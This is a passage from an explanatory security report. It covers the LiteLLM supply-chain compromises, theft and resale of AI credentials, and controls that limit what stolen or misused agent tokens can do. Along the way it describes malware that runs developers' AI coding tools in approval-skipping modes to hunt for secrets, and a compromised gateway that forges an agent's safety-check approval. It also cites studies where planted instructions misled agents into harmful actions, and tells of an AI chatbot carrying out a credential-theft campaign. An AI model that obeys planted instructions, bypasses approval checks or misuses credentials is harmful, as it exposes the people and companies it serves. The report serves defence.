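Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run, were unaffected. The image's package list specified exact versions, so building it never fetched the malicious ones. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers install LiteLLM as a dependency, so companies that had never chosen it could still be affected.

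Sources disagree on whether the thieves were specifically after AI keys. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* argues that their choice of a package with access to all of a company's model keys was no coincidence. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI and reached LiteLLM through the developer tools it used. The other victims support Trend Micro's conclusion. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign through npm packages and another security scanner to Telnyx, a communications package, on March 27. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx links both compromises to a token exposed through Trivy. Even if the thieves reached LiteLLM by accident, its users' keys would still have been valuable to them.

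### Forty minutes or five hours

LiteLLM says that its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Other estimates come from HackerNoon, from Sonatype (quoted on longform.social), from Snyk (republished in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*) and from Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*:

| Estimate by | Exposure | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Quarantine by PyPI |
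| HackerNoon | About 45 minutes | Quarantine at about 11:25 UTC |
| Sonatype | About 2 hours | Removal from PyPI |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | Quarantine at about 13:38 UTC |
| Xygeni | About 5.5 hours | Deletion at about 16:00 UTC |

LiteLLM and Xygeni disagree partly because they count to different events. LiteLLM counts to quarantine, which stops people from installing a package while PyPI investigates, and Xygeni counts to deletion, which removes the files. LiteLLM agrees that deletion took until 16:00.

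This does not explain why HackerNoon and Snyk give quarantine times more than two hours apart. InfoQ seems to count the 40 minutes from McMahon's report rather than from the upload, which may be one source of the confusion. If the 40 minutes did start with the report, the versions were available for longer than LiteLLM says.

A company checking its records should use the longest window. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package without specifying a version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they were affected. However, its published scripts for searching build records cover only jobs between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC by default, so the company would have to extend the search. Xygeni says copies of the files remained on PyPI's delivery network after the deletion. A company's internal mirror could also have kept a copy.

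### The claim of 2,500 victims

Nearly five months later, the security firm CloudSEK said the thieves had harvested credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The organisations included Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* (2026). A second firm, Hudson Rock, supported the claim the next day and released a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen material.

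CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines is hard to reconcile with the short exposure. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day, which works out to about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, including downloads of older, harmless versions. One download can supply many pipelines if a company keeps an internal copy. The total may also include pipelines that the thieves reached through Trivy or another part of the campaign, or repeated counts of one project's pipelines.

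The figure of 2,500 organisations is more plausible because it requires only a small fraction of those downloads. But a company's name in a stolen archive does not prove that the thieves broke into that company. The name might appear only because a contractor's laptop held a password for one of the company's test systems. Hudson Rock also seems to have examined material from the same theft, so its support for the figure is weaker than an independent count would be.

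The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the organisation that owned them insisted it had replaced them. In March, LiteLLM had advised affected users to replace every credential on the machines involved.

### The key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials, deleted about 6,000 old branches (separate lines of development) from its code repository, hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and began signing its Docker images. At the end of the month it released a clean version from a new build system with isolated environments, but that system published malware seven months later.

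*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to May 27, 2026, when someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The team quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the upload and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but failed to revoke the master key.

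An attacker used that key on October 10, 136 days later. The platform held a GitHub token because its agents needed to propose code changes on GitHub. It was an OAuth token with no scope limits, and it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. LiteLLM could instead have given the platform a token for a service account with access to a few repositories. GitHub had issued the OAuth token after a two-factor login and did not ask for the second factor again, even for sensitive changes.

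The attacker used the owner's token to add temporary branches to internal repositories and run build jobs that sent out any secrets they could read. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026), these jobs ran within about a minute, and the attacker deleted their records minutes later. The secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also entered several other internal systems, looking mainly for keys to AI model providers.

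On October 21, the attacker tried to make the release process take its code from a lookalike repository. The change needed approval, which the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection. The rest took only a few hours (all times are UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protection and redirects the release process |
| 11:39–11:40 | LiteLLM's release system publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
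| 11:46 | It publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team becomes aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The package was therefore available for an hour and 44 minutes and the images for about two and a half hours. Removing the images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

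*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that the stealer and the backdoor both ran whenever Python started. The backdoor here is ordinary malware that lets the attacker return, not hidden behaviour in a model. The stealer took a wider range of secrets than the one in March. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the model providers' keys in the gateway's database.

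This time the official Docker images were infected too. Three general-purpose tags, including one ending in "stable", pointed to the malicious image, so a company that requested the stable version could have received malware. LiteLLM's private release for enterprise customers was not affected.

### Why the hardening after March did not prevent October

Most of the changes after March were meant to stop an attacker from stealing a publishing token and uploading a package from outside. LiteLLM planned to replace its permanent publishing tokens with temporary credentials issued to its build system, which would leave less for a compromised scanner to steal. But in October the attacker controlled the build system's instructions, so they did not need to upload anything from outside.

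Checking the signature would not have protected customers either. In October, LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious release, so the signature was valid.

Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that might have slowed the attacker. A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in the company's office. To publish bug fixes more often, LiteLLM had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave less conspicuous records.

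Revoking the master key in May would have blocked the route the attacker took. With a narrower GitHub token, an attacker who reached the agent platform could still have proposed changes to a few repositories but could not have taken over the release process.

### What LiteLLM changed

During the October attack, LiteLLM removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account that it knew was safe. It then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including tokens it had no reason to think the attacker had taken.

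LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and switched to "keyless" signing on November 15 (LiteLLM). The build system now proves its identity each time it signs and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. This would probably not have stopped the October release, because the genuine build system would still have signed the malicious version.

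Build provenance, which LiteLLM had planned to add after March, might have been more useful. It is a signed record of how a release was made and can include where the code came from. If the record for version 1.107.0 had listed the lookalike repository, a customer could have compared it with the real one and rejected the release. Few customers are likely to check this by hand, so their installation software would have to do it.

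In November, LiteLLM changed how often it publishes releases and began trialling a version with long-term support. It also opened a private registry, where it shares fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them (LiteLLM). Its reasoning is that attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw. Companies without access to the registry have to wait longer for those fixes. The security firm Trail of Bits has also examined LiteLLM's code in a programme run with OpenAI. In late November, LiteLLM said it would publish the resulting fixes over three to four weeks.

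### Pinning and waiting

A company can choose when to install its suppliers' releases, even though it can't control how they protect their tokens. It does this by pinning, which means specifying exactly which version to install. If the insurer had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, neither attack would have reached its servers unless somebody deliberately upgraded.

Pinning to a version number or tag is weaker than pinning to a hash. The Trivy attackers moved existing tags to malicious code, so a project that had pinned a tag was still exposed. A pinned hash would not have matched the malicious code. The pin also has to cover the package's own dependencies. LiteLLM's customers were exposed in March because LiteLLM had not pinned a tool used in its build, and no customer could have fixed that.

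Pinned software eventually needs an upgrade, and the upgrade could be the malicious release. The simplest precaution is to wait a day before installing any new release. PyPI and LiteLLM removed the March versions within five and a half hours and the October version within three, so this rule would have avoided both. It works only if somebody else installs the release first and notices the problem, or if a security company scans it. A one-day wait would not help against malware that stayed hidden for a week.

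Waiting too long to update can also cause problems. FutureSearch, whose engineer first reported the malicious March release, became so cautious that it usually stayed a release or two behind. It later deployed an old version of LiteLLM with a fault that disrupted its billing, although a fix had been available for three weeks. Delay is more dangerous when the new release fixes a security flaw. LiteLLM announced the database flaw in its gateway in April, and the first recorded attack came within six days. The insurer could wait a day before installing ordinary updates and have someone review urgent security fixes immediately.

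A company can also reduce its risk of credential theft by installing fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them Mistral AI's official software development kit. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and had never installed the kit.

### Agent frameworks, skills and model repositories

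The same kind of attack reached Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, in November 2026, when two malicious versions were released within 33 minutes. LiteLLM's users also saw malicious versions released in quick succession in March. Blocking bad versions by number works poorly against these attacks, because a company that has just blocked the first version can still install the second. Allowing only approved versions is safer, because new versions stay blocked until someone approves them.

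A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a particular job, such as filling in a spreadsheet. It is a folder consisting largely of text, sometimes with small programs. In August 2026, the security company Zenity described cloned skills, which imitate existing ones. Skills are easy to copy because their files are readable, and a copy can do the advertised job while also doing something harmful. A scanner that looks only for malicious code can miss a harmful instruction in a skill's text, just as it can miss one in a poisoned tool description.

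TechRadar reports that one family of malicious skills has reached 1.7 million downloads, so a high download count is not evidence of safety. The number of victims may be far lower, since automated systems can download the same file many times.

Popularity was not a reliable sign of safety on Hugging Face either. In May 2026, a repository on its trending list was found to contain malware. A model repository can hold programs as well as weights, and some people run those programs without reading them because they think of the download as data. Files in one older weight format can also run code as soon as they are loaded. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of them. The insurer could accept only that format and refuse to run any program that comes with a model, but it would still be exposed to a backdoor in the weights themselves.

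### Malware that uses the victim's own AI tools

A credential stealer normally contains a list of places to search, and it misses secrets that people keep anywhere else. In August 2025, attackers got around this limit by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, on npm. When a developer installed one, the malware checked the machine for a command-line AI tool such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the tool to look through the developer's files for ones likely to contain secrets, including cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where other thieves could copy it.

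The attackers neither altered the AI tools nor needed to break into them, because the malware was already running under the developer's account and could start the tools as the developer would. It tried to run them in modes that skip requests for approval. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the tool could not distinguish the malware's requests from its user's. The search may also be harder for security software to recognise, because coding tools routinely open many files.

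The malware could have searched the files without any AI tool, so removing those tools would not have protected the developers. Running a coding tool in an isolated environment with only the current project would limit what the tool can find, but malware outside that environment could still read everything else in the developer's account. Keeping long-lived keys out of ordinary files is a stronger protection, because neither the malware nor the AI tool could then find them there.

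## How attackers use stolen AI credentials

A credential stealer collects whatever it finds on a machine, and what the thief can do next depends on what each password, token or key permits. At the insurer, there would be four main possibilities:

| Use | Credential that would allow it | What the insurer might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at the insurer's expense | The model provider's API key | A large bill |
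| Reading company data | A read-only token for the shared drive | Perhaps nothing |
| Altering what the assistant reads or answers | A token with editing rights on the drive, or the gateway's master key | Odd decisions on claims |
| Reaching further systems | A password to the store where the insurer keeps its other secrets | Unfamiliar accounts or servers |

### Running models at the victim's expense

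Model providers charge for every token a model reads or writes. A thief with the insurer's key can use the model for free or sell access to it. Almost any price is profit, because the insurer pays for the tokens. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking.

The security company Sysdig estimated in 2024 how much one victim could lose. It assumed that a thief used stolen Amazon cloud credentials to run Claude 2, an Anthropic model, in four of Amazon's regions at once. Each region allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the daily cost is

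500 × $0.016 × 1,440 × 4 = $46,080

If the thief resold all of this at a fifth of the official price, they would earn about $9,200 a day.

Sysdig calculated this maximum from Amazon's limits, not from a victim's bill, and prices and limits have changed since. A monthly spending limit of $50,000 would stop the thief after about 26 hours at that rate, but it would also stop the insurer's own assistant, which uses the same account.

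Attackers who break into a company's cloud account can also run an open-weight model there, where no model provider can monitor what they do with it. Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of doing this, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The victim pays for the computing power instead of tokens, so its bill from a model provider would show nothing unusual.

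### React2Keys

A campaign in November 2026 combined three of the four uses. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* reports that an attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) links the servers to at least 400 organisations and dates the main run to November 9–19. The servers' owners had not fixed a year-old flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and the attacker got in through it.

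IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes an attacker whose software estimated how much each stolen key was worth and tested the most valuable first. It tried AI keys on about ten model providers. It also took login tokens for the coding agent Claude Code and ran model requests that counted against the victims' subscriptions. When a stolen Amazon account did not yet have access to Anthropic's models, a script applied for access in the victim's name.

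The attacker also ran part of the scanning software inside a stolen Amazon account, so the account's owner paid for part of the search for new victims. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* that the victims paid for most of the campaign. The total cost is unclear.

It is also unclear how much of the work AI did. CloudSEK calls the campaign AI-powered, and Faisal (2026), in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations*, writes that AI did much of the work. But ordinary programs can carry out the steps IntelFusions describes, such as checking public lists of new website certificates every three minutes and searching files for text that looks like a key, and IntelFusions attributes none of these steps to a model. The campaign was clearly automated, but that doesn't mean a model made the decisions.

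The evidence for the theft itself is better. CloudSEK recovered the attacker's files, including a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. Such a log can show what the attacker took, but not how much of it they later used or sold. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, describes the attacker as stockpiling valuable credentials, so some of the harm may not have happened yet.

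### Thousands of credentials in six hours

The division of labour is clearer in a case from the second quarter of 2026, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on September 8 in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud account, then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. The chatbot scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses, adapted when something went wrong, and kept changing the internet addresses it used. The campaign collected thousands of credentials in under six hours.

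SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the troubleshooting and the address changes needed no human operator. So the attacker obtained the first access and supplied the plan, and the AI carried it out. Headlines that call the attack autonomous are therefore accurate only about its execution.

The attacker used the network connection of the organisation whose cloud account was compromised, which made the traffic look legitimate. That organisation probably also paid for the computing power, but it is unclear who paid for the chatbot. Google did not name the attacker or the organisation, and it did not give an exact number of credentials or say what happened to them afterwards.

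In an earlier campaign, AI seems to have been more of an assistant. The DFIR Report (2026) describes a criminal's exposed server, which held more than 13,000 files from a large credential-harvesting operation. The files showed that the operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an AI agent program, in daily work to fix faults, coordinate tasks and improve the software that collected the data. The operation also tested stolen access and ranked victims by value.

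Speed matters to a company because a stolen key is useful only until someone revokes it. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Cloudflare learned of the Salesloft Drift theft six days after losing its data, much longer than a six-hour campaign would need.

### Reading company data

A thief who only reads data doesn't change it, so the company may not notice the theft. The React2Keys attacker connected to victims' databases and copied their code repositories with the full history, including any keys that had been deleted from the code.

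Attackers value an AI system's own files as well as documents and customer records. Google has seen extortion gangs steal companies' models, prompts, agent skills and AI research, according to The Hacker News. If an insurer's prompt sets a limit below which the assistant approves claims without an inspection, a fraudster who obtains the prompt knows how large a false claim can be.

An attacker who gets into the insurer's AI gateway can read the requests and replies in its logs, because LiteLLM stores them in plain text. If the gateway also connects agents to their tools, the attacker may obtain the OAuth tokens and passwords for those tools (The Hacker News, 2026).

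### What a gateway administrator can change

An administrator key to a gateway is more dangerous than a model provider's key because it gives control over other people's requests. The administrator manages virtual keys and spending limits, and also chooses which model each name refers to. A thief could send the claims assistant's requests to a cheaper model or to the thief's own server. That server would receive every customer email the assistant processed, and the thief could make it return any reply. The assistant's settings would still show the usual model name.

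Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* examined whether an attacker could change a model's response directly, without tricking the model through a hidden instruction. The researchers found a series of flaws that let them go from an ordinary user's account to administrator rights, and then run their own code on the LiteLLM gateway.

In a demonstration with Claude Code, a compromised LiteLLM gateway replaced the model's response with a request to use a tool. It also rewrote the information that the agent's safety check relied on, so the action appeared to be approved. The researchers made the change through a LiteLLM feature that lets companies run extra code on each request, and it did not appear in the administrator's control panel.

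At the insurer, a customer could send an honest claim that the model recommends rejecting, and the handler could receive a recommendation to pay. This is not prompt injection, because the model never sees a malicious instruction and works as intended. Training the model to resist planted instructions or filtering the documents it reads would therefore not prevent the attack.

Obsidian demonstrated this attack rather than documenting one against a company. The attacker also needs more than a single application's virtual key. But thieves have already looked for the stronger credentials. In April 2026, they tried to get the master key from LiteLLM's database.

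### Poisoning with a stolen credential

A thief with a credential that allows them to edit a system's data can poison the system even if its model has no flaws. For example, if they raise the inspection limit in the claims manual, the assistant will retrieve the manual as usual and accurately repeat the new figure.

Changing one figure in the manual is much more reliable than planting a false document. The fraudster's letter worked only 36% of the time, because it had to outrank other passages and the model then had to follow it over the manual. The edit barely affects how the search ranks the manual, and the model no longer receives a conflicting figure. If the system retrieves the manual for 90% of questions about the limit, the attack should succeed close to 90% of the time.

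The same thief could use a claims handler's login to do longer-lasting damage by relabelling past fraudulent claims as genuine before the next training run. Someone with a model publisher's token could upload an altered model to the publisher's page, where its customers would trust it.

No public incident appears to document an attacker stealing a credential, using it to change an AI system's data, and thereby causing the system to give wrong answers. This sequence remains an inference, although several incidents come close. The tokens taken in the Salesloft Drift theft allowed the attacker to update customer records as well as read them, but published accounts describe only copying data and deleting an export job. In October 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to tamper with LiteLLM's software releases rather than with data that a model reads.

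The closest case to attackers using stolen credentials for poisoning involves TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM. Google told The Hacker News that DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer the group has used since April 2026, also poisons the workspaces of AI assistants. However, malware already on a developer's machine doesn't need a stolen credential to change files there, and The Hacker News report does not describe any wrong answers from the assistants afterward.

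The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. They may be rare because selling a stolen key brings in money faster than rewriting a manual. But they may also go unrecognized, because an edit made with a genuine token looks like ordinary work, and a company that found the error might blame the employee whose token was used.

### Reaching further systems

Attackers often use one stolen credential to get others. In the React2Keys campaign, the attacker used a single credential to take everything in a victim's secrets manager, where a company stores its passwords and keys. The attacker also used stolen GitHub tokens to search the rest of a victim's code for more secrets.

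Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who went from a developer's machine to full control of a company's cloud account in less than 72 hours. They used language models to help collect credentials, then exploited the fact that the cloud platform relied on the company's build service to authenticate the programs it ran.

The largest recent theft to involve a company's own AI tool was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Attackers took $6.34 billion on October 29, 2026, after months inside its systems, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea.

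Binance published the findings of its investigation on November 3. According to the summary in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers used a fake job interview, then a tampered developer tool, then one of Binance's internal AI tools. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) adds that they had compromised an employee's computer. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

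Google Cloud describes a smaller theft that also began with deception, in which North Korean attackers moved from a personal connection into a company's cloud systems and stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

An internal AI tool can help a thief in two ways. It may have access that the employee lacks, which would make it another confused deputy. Even with only the employee's access, it can search thousands of documents and explain how the company's systems connect, which might otherwise take an intruder weeks to work out. A thief using a claims handler's laptop at the insurer could ask the assistant how the company approves large payments.

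## Limiting what a stolen or misused credential can do

An attacker can copy a credential and use it from another machine, as the thieves did with Drift's tokens, or mislead the agent that holds it, for instance with instructions in a customer's email. A control that stops one of these attacks can be useless against the other. If a token works only from the insurer's own server, a thief elsewhere can't use it, but a misled assistant on that server still can.

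### When someone copies a credential

The simplest protection is to make credentials expire, as OAuth access tokens usually do. But a program needs to prove its identity each time it asks for a new token. If it does so with a permanent key stored in a settings file, a thief can take that key instead.

Workload identity removes the need for the permanent key. Because the platform starts each program itself, it can give the program proof of its identity, which the program exchanges for short-lived access tokens for other services. GitGuardian recommends moving to this approach and names SPIFFE, a framework for such identities. Engineers at the insurer would not have to paste a key anywhere, but a thief who controlled the assistant's machine could still request tokens in the assistant's name.

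A company can also tie a token to one program. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, does this with a private key that the program keeps and uses to sign a proof for every request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) explains that the proof includes the web address, the time, a one-time identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a new proof, and the server rejects an old one because its identifier has already been used. Hagverdiyev's version rejected a stolen token sent without its key, a reused proof and a proof made for a different address. DPoP fails if malware takes the private key along with the token, so the key is safest in hardware that never releases it.

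Many services still accept only permanent API keys. A company can keep these in a secrets manager, and programs can fetch them when needed. GitGuardian argues that developers who have a reliable place to store keys stop improvising their own, and that central storage makes it much simpler to replace keys automatically. But a secrets manager is also an attractive target, and the React2Keys attacker used a single credential to steal all the keys in one. The insurer should therefore let the claims assistant fetch only its own keys.

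### When the agent is misled

Expiry and binding don't help against a misled agent, because its requests come from the right program with a valid token. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how often planted instructions made agents misuse valid permissions. Across four models, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose its steps one by one, and 79.05% when it planned them first. The attacks were carefully crafted, and their success rates were far higher than those in the public competition of late 2025. Still, no model in that competition resisted every attack, so a company needs limits that still apply when an attack on the model succeeds.

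The most important limit is narrow permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a company should set them. For the burst pipe, they might look like this:

| Level | Possible limit at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | No tool for deleting claims |
| Each use of a tool | No draft payment before the policy check |
| Details of the request | Payment only to the policyholder, up to the estimate |
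| Data returned | Details of the cover, but no medical notes |
| Authority passed to other agents | No database access for an agent that only reads estimates |

Each agent also needs its own identity. If the claims assistant shares an account with a marketing assistant, the account needs the permissions of both, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. The company can't cut off one without stopping the other.

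Systems have to check permissions at every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. After an attacker compromises its scheduling add-on, the agent can still call sensitive account functions because nothing checks the new requests. Checking each request takes little time. In Hagverdiyev's tests, a typical request took about 2 milliseconds with a broad token and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program decided whether to allow it.

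The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The insurer should build the approval into the payment system. If only the assistant's software requires it, a thief with the payment key can skip that step.

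The insurer can also restrict outgoing connections so that the assistant's machine can reach only the mail server, the database, the payment system and the AI gateway. A misled agent or malware then couldn't send data directly to an attacker's website. Data could still leave through the permitted destinations, however. The assistant has to email customers, and an email can carry stolen data. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service.

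### What a credential broker can and cannot prevent

A credential broker is a program that holds credentials and sits between the agent and the services it uses. When the model sends a request to read a claim, the broker adds the token, forwards the request to the database and returns only the result. The model cannot reveal the token because it never receives it, as long as the agent cannot access the broker's files and the broker removes the token from any error message that repeats it.

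However, the model can misuse the token without seeing it. If a hostile email causes the assistant to request every claim in the database, a simple broker adds the token to that request too, and the claims leak even though the token stays secret. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with the broker supplying the authority.

To prevent misuse, the broker has to check whether the task justifies the request. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that the credential service and the software that assigns tasks must make this decision, rather than the agent, because a company can't trust an agent to limit its own access.

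### One theft with two different credentials

Suppose the insurer's claims system holds 5,000 claims, a year's work at 20 claims per working day. An administrator can read, change or delete each claim, or approve a payment on it. The table compares a permanent administrator key with a token that can read one claim for one hour.

| | Administrator key | One-claim token |
|---|---|---|
| Claims within reach | 5,000 | 1 |
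| Actions on each claim | 4 | 1 |
| Combinations of claim and action | 20,000 | 1 |
| Time available | Until someone revokes it (8,760 hours if that takes a year) | At most 1 hour |
| What a thief can do | Copy, falsify or delete any claim, and approve payments | Read one claim |
| What a misled assistant can do | The same | Disclose the claim it is handling |

If a fraudster's email misleads the assistant while it holds the one-claim token, the claim it discloses is probably the fraudster's own.

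A narrow scope limits copying more than a short lifetime does. The thieves who entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, so an administrator token that lasted an hour would have given them plenty of time. A short lifetime matters more when a thief finds the token weeks later in an old log or wants to return later.

The narrow token also has drawbacks. The assistant can no longer check for fraud by comparing a claim with earlier ones. The service that issues the tokens needs authority over every claim, so the insurer has to protect it at least as carefully as the old key. An attacker who stays on the assistant's machine can collect each token as it arrives. That would expose 100 claims in a working week, but these are just 2% of the total, and the attacker could only read them.

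### Tests of narrower permissions

Hagverdiyev's October 2026 experiment tested whether narrow tokens stop a misled agent. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to summarize a file, and the file contains an instruction to delete it. The study used 128 such scenarios, involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each time a model chose an action, Hagverdiyev submitted the same request with a broad token and with three kinds of narrow token, so any difference in the outcome came from the permissions and not from a change in the model's behavior.

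With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model, for a total of 1,649 harmful actions in 6,374 decisions. With the narrow tokens, there were no harmful actions, and the server never refused a request that the task allowed. The models were just as misled with the narrow tokens, but the server refused their harmful requests.

As Hagverdiyev points out, a correctly enforced limit should produce a result of zero. The experiment also didn't test the hardest part, setting the permissions for each task, because the researcher wrote them by hand. A narrow token doesn't stop misuse within its limits. In an earlier trial, an agent made a legitimate payment twice. To prevent that, the payment system has to record which payments it has already made.

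Noyan tested software that decides on the permissions automatically. The data consisted of 600 tasks at a fictional company with 15 permissions, weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk. Four had the highest weight, eight the middle one and three the lowest, so an agent with all of them scored

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure, leaving about 22 points. When a small language model also predicted, from each task's description, which permissions the task needed, the reduction rose to 84.4%, leaving about 5 points.

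But the software also withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistakes as reductions in risk. Noyan had decided beforehand that a company could realistically enforce such a system only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a necessary permission. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions, 11% of tasks did, but 42% received unnecessary permissions, compared with 23% for the smaller model at the same settings. An attacker who can influence the task description may also be able to obtain extra permissions.

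*PRISM* (2026) instead learns which tools an agent needs by removing some and checking whether it still completes its tasks. This cut the reach of a compromised agent from 100% to 15.9%, and the agent completed 78.2% of its tasks. By their own measures, both methods removed about 84% of the exposure, while roughly a fifth of tasks had problems. Some of the failures in the *PRISM* test may have been unrelated to permissions.

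Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

Expert advice and lessons from incidents are the main support for the other controls: workload identity, secrets managers, brokers, separate agent identities and limits on outgoing connections. The reasoning behind them is sound, but there seems to be no controlled measurement of how much any of them reduces a company's losses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that researchers have not agreed on how to judge such controls, and suggests counting wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

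### What the six agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on May 1, 2026 supports most of these controls. Its main recommendations on access are:

- Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.
- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of agents, and refuse any agent that is not on it.
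- Replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use.
- Check identity and permission centrally for every request.
- Don't let agents change their own permissions or write to the logs.
- Start with little access and add more in stages, with a way to return to an earlier version.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is much harder for companies to accept, because an agent is most valuable when it can do varied work across several systems. Sorting emails would save the insurer far less time than checking the cover and drafting the payment. Companies are also unlikely to wait. In January 2026, 73% of the 228 IT and security professionals surveyed for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) expected agents to become very important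 or critical within a year. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that the advice has no legal force, and suggests that companies consider it alongside business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk.

The agencies say that nobody can yet verify that an agent is safe, and that existing tests cover real conditions only partly and can miss critical problems. Until tests and standards improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

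This advice is a judgement about caution, made without estimating how much benefit an organisation would lose by following it or how much harm it would prevent. It is most convincing for actions that nobody can undo, such as disclosing a customer's medical history, and less convincing for a draft that a person checks before anyone uses it. An insurer that decides to keep its assistant can still follow the rest of the guidance.

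### How long keys last and how many agents share them

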